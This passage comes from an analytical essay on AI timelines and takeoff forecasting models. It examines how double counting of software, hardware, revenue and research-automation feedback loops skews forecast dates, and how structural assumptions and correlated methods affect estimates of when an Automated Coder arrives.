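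growth rate of S = θ·S^(−φ)·I^λ

where I is investment in software research and the other symbols are constants. Hardware follows an equation of the same form. AI has no separate term in either equation. It speeds up research by enlarging the economy that pays for it, so the model can't count AI researchers once as workers and again as the money spent on them.

In *GATE*, an imaginary planner sets investment to maximise the value of consumption over time, so there is also no spending trend to which a forecaster might add AI revenue. This removes one kind of overlap, but the accuracy of the results then depends on how closely real investors behave like the planner, who in the basic version foresees the future perfectly. Optional extensions let the planner be uncertain or undervalue research.

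Davidson's report gave a median date of 2043 for AI that could do nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that newer data on compute and algorithms move the Full Takeoff Model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, and that *GATE* gives 2034 with its median parameters. The Full Takeoff Model includes a "wake-up", when investors notice AI's economic potential and begin to spend more. If someone updates the model with spending figures from the recent boom but doesn't also move the wake-up into the past, the model counts the boom twice.

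### Two fading loops that accelerate together

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden asked more narrowly whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress through better software alone, leaving out better chips, more chips and the revenue that pays for them. Software is worth studying separately because developers can use a new algorithm almost immediately, while a new chip takes a long time to produce at scale. But a software feedback loop that fades with fixed hardware may not fade when hardware improves too.

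An invented example shows why. Let S be software efficiency and H the amount of computing power. AI labour is proportional to S·H, because better software lets each chip run more AI workers and more computing power runs more of them. This labour improves both software and hardware, while further improvements get harder to find:

growth rate of S ∝ (S·H)^0.4 · S^(−0.5) = S^(−0.1) · H^0.4

growth rate of H ∝ (S·H)^0.2 · H^(−0.4) = S^0.2 · H^(−0.2)

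If hardware stays fixed, only S^(−0.1) changes, and each doubling of software efficiency takes about 7% longer than the last. If software stays fixed, each doubling of hardware takes about 15% longer. Both loops fade. Their exponents form a matrix:

| | Effect of more S | Effect of more H |
|---|---|---|
| On the growth rate of S | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| On the growth rate of H | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The two loops accelerate together if this matrix has a positive eigenvalue, which here means that some combination of growth in S and H raises both growth rates. The eigenvalues solve λ² + 0.3λ − 0.06 = 0 and are about 0.14 and −0.44, so the loops do accelerate together. For two loops that each fade on their own, an easier test is whether the product of the exponents with which they help each other, here 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, exceeds the product of their own drags, here 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If each helped the other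 with an exponent of only 0.1, the first product would be 0.01, and the loops would fade even when combined.

In the long run, software in this example grows twice as fast as hardware on a log scale. When software efficiency doubles, hardware grows by a factor of 2^0.5, which multiplies the growth rate of software by 2^0.2. Improvements also become harder to find, which multiplies it by 2^(−0.1). Together these raise the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. The table starts when software is doubling every 12 months and hardware every 24.

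| What happens to hardware | Software doubling time now | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays fixed | 12 months | 16.2 | 20.3 |
| It keeps doubling every 24 months | 12 months | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| AI labour improves it | 12 months | 7.8 | 3.7 |

In the second row, software progress speeds up until its doubling time levels off at six months. Only the third row has no such limit. Its equations reach infinity after about 14 years, but physical limits would make them useless long before then.

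The acceleration in the last row comes from the interaction between the loops. A forecaster who dropped one loop because both involve AI improving AI would instead predict that progress keeps slowing.

The loops in the example can still overlap in their use of AI labour, which appears in both equations. An AI worker designing a chip can't improve a training algorithm at the same time. If the forecaster estimates each loop as if it had the whole workforce, but the workforce is actually split equally, software progress falls to 0.5^0.4, or 76%, of the estimate and hardware progress to 0.5^0.2, or 87%. Splitting the workforce doesn't change the exponents, so the loops still accelerate, but they start more slowly.

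The example also exaggerates how fast hardware responds. *GATE* points out that better software improves every chip a company already owns, while a better chip design improves only new purchases. If a design doubles the operations per dollar but a company has spent only a third of its chip budget on it so far, its total computing power is only 33% higher than with the old design. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes two hardware loops because they have different delays. In one, AI improves chip technology, and in the other, it helps produce more chips. Forecasters who combine these loops have to keep a chip's quality separate from the number of chips, since total computing power already reflects both.

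In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the same reasoning to a network of research fields. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. They find that tasks AI can't yet do don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. But the simulation is simple, and double counting is easiest when calibrating such a model to past trends.

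The AI Futures Model simulates only AI software research, although it allows for growth in a company's compute. Lifland adjusted for the missing loops by hand, raising the probability of reaching superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, partly because AI might automate chip research, chip production and the wider economy. He thinks these could keep progress going in cases where improvements in research taste alone would not, which is the interaction in the two-loop example. The adjustment should cover only growth in compute beyond what the model already assumes, since some growth in compute will happen without such automation.

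### Chips and money in the compute trend

Suppose a forecaster in the two-loop example sees hardware doubling every 24 months and treats this as a background trend. They then add the effect of AI labour on hardware, which would be enough by itself to produce the same doubling time. In their forecast, hardware starts out growing twice as fast as it really does. Software growth initially accelerates by about 21% a year instead of 7%, because the help from hardware doubles while the drag from software improvements becoming harder to find stays the same.

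People do most chip research, so AI labour accounts for only a small part of the trend in hardware progress. But the trend included feedback even before modern AI. Better chips have long powered better chip design tools, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. A forecaster who extends past hardware progress and adds a loop for AI chip design should count in that loop only what AI contributes beyond the tools engineers already used.

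Reinvested revenue is harder to separate from the existing spending trend. Suppose AI companies spend $10 billion on compute this year, $4 billion of it from AI revenue and the rest from investors. Total spending has been doubling every year, while revenue has been growing fourfold. If both trends continue, next year's total will be $20 billion, $16 billion from revenue and $4 billion from investors. A forecaster who extends the trend to $20 billion and then adds $16 billion of reinvested revenue gets $36 billion, which counts the $16 billion twice.

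The year after that, the trend reaches $40 billion and revenue reaches $64 billion. If companies spend all that revenue on compute, spending will be $24 billion above the trend even with no money from investors. That $24 billion is real acceleration, and a forecaster who ignored the revenue loop would miss it. Forecasters can either extend the trend in total spending or model revenue and outside investment separately, but they can't add a revenue loop to the total trend without counting some revenue twice.

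Even the investors' $6 billion may depend on revenue, because investors expect AI to earn it back. When revenue arrives, some of it only replaces or repays money that companies already spent on chips. A forecaster who counts revenue as new funding for compute should subtract that part.

Readers can easily mistake what a baseline includes, as the AI 2027 forecast shows. The LessWrong post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* described the forecast's estimates for going from top scores on RE-Bench to a Superhuman Coder, whose medians added up to between 30 and 75 months, as covering software progress only. Lifland replied that the estimates already included recent growth in compute. A reader who added compute growth again, weighting it equally with software progress as the AI 2027 code did, would have wrongly halved the estimates to between 15 and 38 months.

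AI 2027's estimates for the stages after a Superhuman Coder exclude growth in compute. Someone adding a chip loop to the forecast would therefore include all compute growth in those stages, but only growth beyond the recent trend in the first stage.

### Researchers in the software trend

Software efficiency has risen while AI companies were hiring more researchers and buying more compute for experiments. Some of that growth was needed just to keep efficiency rising at the same rate. In the earlier example of diminishing returns, research effort had to grow 1.73-fold a year for software efficiency to triple each year.

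Suppose companies now stop hiring, and AI workers supply the 1.73-fold annual growth in effort instead. Software efficiency continues to triple each year. AI does a growing share of the research, but progress doesn't speed up because AI has only replaced the growth in human effort. A forecaster who extends the tripling and adds the AI workers on top assumes that effort triples each year, and so predicts ninefold annual growth in software efficiency. That forecast would be right only if companies kept hiring as before.

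The same growth in effort affects estimates of how strong the software loop is. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional model, in which forecasters compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the research inputs that produced it. If software has grown faster than the inputs, returns to research are high enough for the loop to accelerate once AI does all the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measures research effort by the number of human researchers and finds that software has probably grown faster.

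*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures effort more broadly. It weights the growth rates of human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that help with research by each input's share of research spending. An invented example shows that the choice of inputs can reverse the conclusion. In this example, the AI help is still negligible, and all growth rates are on a log scale.

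| Quantity | Growth per year | Share of research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1.0 | |
| Human researchers | 0.3 | 40% |
| Compute for experiments | 1.2 | 60% |
| Research effort, weighted | 0.84 | 100% |

With researchers as the only input, the return to research is 1.0 / 0.3, or 3.3, which is above the threshold of 1. With both researchers and compute for experiments as inputs, it is 1.0 / 0.84, or 1.2. If better software multiplies only the labour and compute for experiments stays fixed, 40% of research effort benefits from the loop. The loop's strength is then 1.2 × 0.4, or about 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the loop fades.

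The higher figure counts progress from experiments on a growing number of chips as a return to researchers. If the forecaster then adds a loop for better and more plentiful chips, the forecast counts those chips twice, in the exaggerated return to researchers and in the chip loop. With the lower figure, the forecaster can add the chip loop without this double counting, and the combination could then accelerate again.

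Data on research effort still leave out AI's contribution. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* finds no figures for the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems. If this input has been growing fast, leaving it out underestimates the growth in research effort and overestimates the return to research. The forecaster would then be using progress that AI helped to produce as evidence of how much human researchers can achieve.

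### Software gains that depend on compute

Some algorithms become more valuable as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in software efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They could explain a gain of about 3,360-fold by extrapolating their own experiments to 2023 training runs and adding results from other research.

| Source of the gain | Factor at the scale of 2023 |
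|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 |
| Other improvements | 2.6 |

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in log terms. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain, even after including rough estimates for better data and other improvements they had not tested.

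Gundlach and colleagues also quantify the earlier case, in which a developer keeps the same transformer design while compute grows about fourfold a year. The developer's software efficiency, measured against an LSTM, grows by 63% a year, but this growth would stop if compute stopped growing. An analysis of a software-only loop would therefore include growth that requires more chips if it assumed that software would keep improving by 63% a year on fixed chips.

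In a model with several loops, this gain should be counted as part of the effect of hardware on software. If the forecaster credits it to research and also lets faster hardware growth speed up software, the model counts part of the benefit of new chips twice. But leaving the gain out would also be wrong, because it increases when compute grows faster. If compute growth rose from about fourfold to eightfold a year and the same relation held, the transformer's advantage would roughly double each year instead of growing by 63%.

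A model that multiplies compute by a single number for software efficiency can't represent how that efficiency varies with scale. *GATE* lists this as one of its limitations. Forecasters could instead write software efficiency as a function of both the algorithm and the amount of compute. New discoveries would then change the function, while larger training runs would change only its compute input.

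A smaller role for research has some independent support. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that Ho and colleagues' estimate could be about ten times too high, because larger training runs also tended to use better algorithms. That would reduce 22,000 to about 2,200, the same order of magnitude as 3,360. The agreement isn't proof, because the 3,360 is extrapolated from tiny networks.

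Their result could also change if someone found better settings for LSTMs, which researchers have studied much less at large scales than transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the estimated scaling difference between the two designs by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. Training data may explain part of the remaining 6.5-fold gap, but they did not run experiments on it, and their study ends before reasoning models became widespread. The 88% is therefore a poor guide to how much of today's software progress depends on compute.

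The scale of experiments can also limit the discovery of new algorithms. A change that greatly improves a large training run may help little, or even do harm, in a small experiment. A large AI workforce with a fixed number of chips could test many more ideas on paper and in small networks but miss some of the most valuable ones. More chips would then help software research in a way that more AI workers could not.

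## How far do forecasts move when the model's structure changes?

Changing one structural assumption can move the forecast date for automated coding by a few months to two decades. The assumed bend in the time horizon trend has the largest effect. Models without a time horizon avoid that sensitivity, but they rely just as heavily on another guess about how quickly automation increases as AI becomes more capable. In August 2026, three methods of estimating when an Automated Coder will arrive gave similar dates. The methods share authors, data and most of their equations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

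### The dates side by side

Every model in the table includes research automation.

| Model and publication date | Parameters | Milestone | Bend in the horizon trend | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 model, April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman Coder | Yes | January 2027 |
| AI 2027 model, April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman Coder | No | September 2028 |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman Coder | Yes | December 2031 |
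| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | In most runs | Late 2030 |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Yes | 2029 |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | No | 2034 |
| The same, with a four-month doubling time | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | No | 2030 |
| Kwa's model, February 2026 | Kwa | 99% of AI research automated | No time horizon | 2032 |
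| AI Futures Model with uplift method, August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | No time horizon | October 2027 |

Only rows with the same milestone are comparable. The third and fourth rows come from the same model and forecaster, but a Superhuman Coder is a more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder and is forecast about a year later. Kwa's milestone covers all AI research, not just coding. The dates from *GATE* (2034) and the Full Takeoff Model (late 2020s or early 2030s) are for AGI, which is broader still.

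The first three rows are single runs with every parameter at its median, while the fourth and the last two are medians of many runs. The last row also uses eight more months of data than the December rows, so the gap between them reflects the extra data as well as the change of method.

### Switching off the bend

Removing the bend delays the Superhuman Coder by 20 months in the AI 2027 model. The same change delays the Automated Coder by five years in Kokotajlo's version of the newer model, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

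The milestones differ, but the strength of automation probably explains much of the gap. Removing the bend from the AI 2027 model adds about 36 months of progress at the 2024 pace, but automation is so strong in that model that this progress takes less than 20 months. In the newer model, automation speeds up progress much less before the milestone, and compute and staff grow more slowly in later years, so extra progress takes longer. A model that overstates automation therefore also understates how much its forecast depends on the bend.

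Kokotajlo's date moves earlier, to 2030, if the horizon doubles every four months instead of the 5.5 he assumed at the time. The shorter doubling time by itself would cut the time to the milestone from eight years to 5.8, which would put it in late 2031. The model's date is earlier than that, probably because more of the progress happens before compute growth slows.

The 2029 and 2030 forecasts correspond to two readings of METR's recent data. In one, the trend bends upward from a moderate present rate. In the other, it has jumped to a faster steady rate. The forecasts are only a year apart, so the choice of reading hardly matters here as long as the forecaster counts the recent speed-up only once. In April 2026, Kokotajlo adopted the four-month doubling time and kept the upward bend. This avoids double counting only if he bases the bend on the conceptual arguments about long tasks and not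 on the recent speed-up.

He also doubts that he should keep his other parameters fixed when he removes the bend. He thinks someone who insists on an exponential trend must mean something different by a time horizon, and so might require a different time horizon for an Automated Coder. Lowering the requirement from three years to one month would remove about five doublings, which would take more than two years at 5.5 months each. Part of the five-year delay may therefore come from combining an exponential trend with a requirement chosen for a different kind of trend.

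Kwa reported a still larger swing, from 2028 to 2049. The 2049 date comes from setting d = 1, which means no bend. Lifland's version of the model required a horizon of about 125 years, compared with three in Kokotajlo's, which adds more than five doublings. With d at 0.92, those late doublings each need only a little over a third as much effective compute as the next doubling from the present. If d is 1, they each need just as much as the next one, and they come after compute growth has slowed.

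A participant in the discussion of the model tested whether it matters which of these parameters causes a delay. Raising d to 0.99 moved the forecast to January 2040 for the Automated Coder and March 2044 for superintelligence. Returning d to its original value and lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months instead gave December 2039 and February 2044. Both changes affect the dates by raising the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, so forecasters who disagree about d, the doubling time and the required horizon can still get the same dates.

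### Kwa's model with eight parameters

Kwa wanted a model that people could understand more easily and that did not depend on d. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, he uses two equations:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E½ / (C·S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. E½ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks. In the first equation, software improves faster with more labour and compute, and more slowly as S rises and the easier improvements run out. In the second, automation rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.

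The factor 1/(1 − f) is the labour speed-up from automation described earlier. In this model, AI is never the bottleneck on the tasks it can do, and f never quite reaches 100%. The model does not include a time horizon, a superexponential term or research taste as a separate factor.

Kwa describes most of these choices as conservative. One is not, because his equation lets unlimited compute produce unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers, whereas in the AI Futures Model the shortage of labour would eventually limit progress.

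His parameters are educated guesses, partly from other timelines models.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Share of research automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v, the slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| α + ζ, the combined returns to labour and compute | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of that sum | 12% to 35% |
| β, how quickly improvements get harder | 0.3 to 1 |
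| Human researchers | Double each year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

The note gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. A rough calculation helps explain these dates. If AI can do 37.5% of tasks, the ratio of automated to manual tasks is 0.6. At 99% automation, the ratio is 99, which is 165 times as high. If 1/v is 2.85, the middle of its range, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about two million, to get there. At 13-fold growth a year, that takes 5.7 years, which puts 99% automation in autumn 2031. But growth in compute and staff slows and improvements get harder, which adds a year or more.

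Research automation matters little in this calculation. If AI help stayed at its January 2026 level, effective compute would reach the same two-million-fold increase less than a year later. Labour has a small exponent, about 0.21 in the middle of Kwa's ranges, so even a 60-fold increase in labour raises research output only about 2.4-fold. Kwa notes that software grows subexponentially in his simulations. Automation partly offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements, but it does not produce an explosion before 2032.

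### A baseline that includes today's AI help

Kwa sets the automated share and the growth of software efficiency for the same month, January 2026, so the fivefold growth already includes the effect of the AI people were using then. Later growth depends on how much more AI helps than it did that month. When the automated share rises from 37.5% to 90%, the labour multiplier rises from 1.6 to 10, so labour contributes 6.25 times as much as before, not 10 times.

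A forecaster who treated fivefold growth as the rate without AI, then applied the full multiplier, would count the first factor of 1.6 twice. With α at 0.21, software would start out growing 5.9-fold a year instead of fivefold. This would move the date by only a month or two, because faster research uses up the easier improvements sooner. The same mistake would move the date much further in a model without diminishing returns.

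Kwa's method depends on the fivefold figure being accurate for January 2026. If the figure reflects earlier years, when AI helped less, the true rate in January was higher and his forecast is slightly too late.

### Whether simplicity removes the uncertainty

In the note's sensitivity analysis, β and 1/v affect the date most. A β of 0.9 still gives 2034, and 1/v has to exceed 3.6 to push 99% automation into 2036. A date after 2036 would require both slow automation and a high β. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

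| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed for 99% automation | Time at 13-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,100-fold | 3.0 years |
| 2.85 | 2 million-fold | 5.7 years |
| 4.2 | 2 billion-fold | 8.4 years |

A forecaster who removes d therefore still needs to know how effective compute translates into useful work, and the range for 1/v covers six orders of magnitude. That range may be easier to narrow, because researchers can observe automation directly, but nobody had narrowed it when Kwa wrote the note.

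One of the builders of the AI Futures Model made a similar objection in the discussion of the note. The builder thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and doubted that uplift data gave tighter estimates than time horizons. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than his model's forecast. Both agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better basis for forecasts by the end of 2026.

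Kwa replied with a calculation that used the same S-shaped curve. Kwa assumed an uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026, which corresponds to 37.5% automation, and at most 20% automation at the start of 2025. If automation continued along that curve, AI would be able to do 95% of research once its time horizon reached 14 years, compared with 125 years in Lifland's version. Kwa therefore thought even rough uplift estimates made the latest dates less likely.

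During the exchange, the 1.6 turned out to be out of date and should have been 1.8. Repeating the calculation with 1.8 gives a horizon of about one year instead of 14. If such a small correction changes the result that much, uplift estimates from 2025 and early 2026 can't determine the speed of automation very well.

Other readers questioned the equations. One added bottlenecks between tasks and found that they delayed the date by perhaps two years, less than expected. The shape of the automation curve and the assumed growth of compute mattered more. Another was uncomfortable that the model, like many others, has no term for data. A third objected to counting a narrower range of dates as an advantage in itself, since a simple model's assumptions can hide uncertainty. This is a fair warning about the S-shaped curve, which assumes that automating the last tasks will be about as hard, relative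 to those that remain, as automating the earlier ones.

### Extrapolating uplift

The AI Futures Project adopted uplift as its preferred method in August 2026. The method's simplest version needs only three numbers: the current coding uplift, how fast uplift is growing, and the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives. It extrapolates uplift minus 1, which is zero when AI doesn't help.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

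| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Months until the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 |

The last row shows the main advantage. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. With time horizons, going from a requirement of one month to one of 100 years takes about ten doublings.

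But the present uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, because it is based on a METR study whose result was probably biased downward by developers' reluctance to work without AI. He also considered an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4 and a private estimate of 1.7 for research labour as a whole. Better trials may not resolve the uncertainty. Filan said in an AXRP interview, which he recorded while working at METR, that METR could no longer really measure uplift because nobody wanted to give up AI.

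The doubling time also depends on Anthropic's surveys, which gave an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. Uplift minus 1 grew 12-fold in those seven months, so it doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was above Anthropic's long-run capability trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

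The two surveys aren't really comparable. The first figure is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the second is a geometric mean. The growth rate is also very sensitive to the first figure because that figure is close to 1. The doubling time was 1.4 months if the true uplift in September was 1.1, and 2.7 months if it was 1.5. The group argues that if staff exaggerate their uplift, this affects the trend only if the exaggeration has been increasing. That holds if the constant factor by which people exaggerate applies to uplift minus 1, but not if it applies to uplift itself.

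When the group uses the uplift method in its full model, doublings get shorter as AI approaches full automation, and AI help speeds up the growth of effective compute. A reader of the AI Futures Project's update quotes Kokotajlo's median from this version as October 2027, seven months earlier than the simple calculation gives. The August model includes present AI help in its baseline, so this doesn't necessarily count AI help twice. But present uplift affects both the distance to the Automated Coder and the strength of research automation, so an inflated survey result makes the forecast too early in two ways.

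A more basic objection in the same reader discussion was that however much AI speeds up programmers, it is no use to a company that has none unless it can work alone. In Kwa's formula, an uplift of 20 means that AI can do 95% of the work and people must do the rest. One reply to the objection was that AI will take over coding gradually, so uplift is a reasonable indicator of how close AI is to working alone. That seems right as a rough guide, but programmers could become much more than 20 times as productive before a company can do without them.

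### Extrapolating revenue and the pace of AI 2027

The group's revenue method assumes that the leading AI company's annualised revenue grows exponentially with its capabilities, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is about a year of progress. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead expect a slowdown and use median growth rates of fivefold to sevenfold a year. They then guess the company's revenue when it first has an Automated Coder. In April, the AI Futures Project had suggested one possible signal, which is when AI coding revenue seems about to exceed the combined income of all software engineers.

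*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in a single quarter. Suppose an Automated Coder corresponds to $1 trillion in annualised revenue, an invented figure. Starting from $40 billion, revenue would reach that level in 1.8 years if it grew sixfold each year, or in 2.9 years if it tripled each year, as OpenAI's did. The forecast therefore depends on which company's growth the forecaster extrapolates.

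Revenue can also grow without better AI, such as when more businesses adopt existing models or AI companies use more of their chips to serve customers. The group acknowledges these factors and tries to account for them in its parameters. One reader of the update trusted the revenue-based method least of the three, another called revenue an unreliable proxy for capability, and a third noted that competition could hold revenue down even as capabilities improved.

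These other causes create an overlap if a model also includes research automation. Suppose revenue grows tenfold a year, with better AI and wider adoption each contributing a factor of 3.2. If automation then doubles the pace of AI progress but not the pace of adoption, revenue should grow 32-fold a year. A model that attributes all the original growth to capability would predict 100-fold growth, because it would speed up adoption too.

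Kokotajlo also compares events with the AI 2027 scenario. The group estimates that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75%, the 21 months from April 2025 to the scenario's Automated Coder become 28, which gives mid-2027. At 60%, the date is early 2028. Most of the scenario's acceleration comes after the period the group has graded, so the method assumes that progress will accelerate as sharply as in the scenario, but somewhat later.

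### Three methods that agree

Kokotajlo was struck that the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods "gave basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the parameters without calculating the results, and the agreement made him slightly more confident. The group concedes that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

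Besides having the same authors, the three methods use the same projection of effective compute. Each estimates the capability level that an Automated Coder needs, then uses that projection to forecast when AI will reach it. Much of their data also comes from the same models. If Anthropic releases an unusually good coding model, METR measures a longer horizon, staff report more uplift, and revenue rises.

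An example shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose that each of three methods has a standard deviation of 12 months, and that the correlation between any two methods' errors is ρ. The standard deviation of their average is

12 × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the average | Equivalent number of independent methods | Typical gap between two methods (standard deviation) |
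|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 months | 3 | 17 months |
| 0.5 | 9.8 months | 1.5 | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 11.2 months | 1.15 | 7.6 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 1 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.8, two additional methods reduce the standard deviation by less than a month, and even an unlimited number of methods of the same kind would leave it at 10.7 months.

The last column shows why close agreement is ambiguous. Independent methods with this much uncertainty would often differ by a year or more. If three methods agree to within a few months, they may all be right, but it is at least as plausible that they share a large error.

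The group avoids some of this problem by taking a weighted mixture of the methods' results, drawing some runs from each, instead of averaging the dates. A mixture of three identical distributions is just as wide as any one of them, so agreement between the methods doesn't make the model's own forecast more certain. Kokotajlo's extra confidence comes from an adjustment he made afterwards.

Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and methods, but their August medians for the Automated Coder were 26 months apart. In the discussion of the update by Lifland and colleagues, a reader noted that the two men's forecasts for more advanced AI hadn't converged either, which Lifland found somewhat concerning. If one person's three methods agree more closely than two people using the same methods, that person's judgement probably explains much of the agreement.

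Kwa's 2032 date isn't fully independent of the group's work either. He took some of his parameters from existing timelines models, and his projection of compute after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. His result shows that a much simpler set of equations can give a similar date from similar assumptions. That helps with finding mistakes in the equations but not with checking the assumptions.

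An error in the August forecasts came to light within three months. All three methods used the same equations for research automation, which badly underestimated the acceleration implied by METR's assessment of Anthropic. Because the methods shared this error, their agreement did not reveal it.
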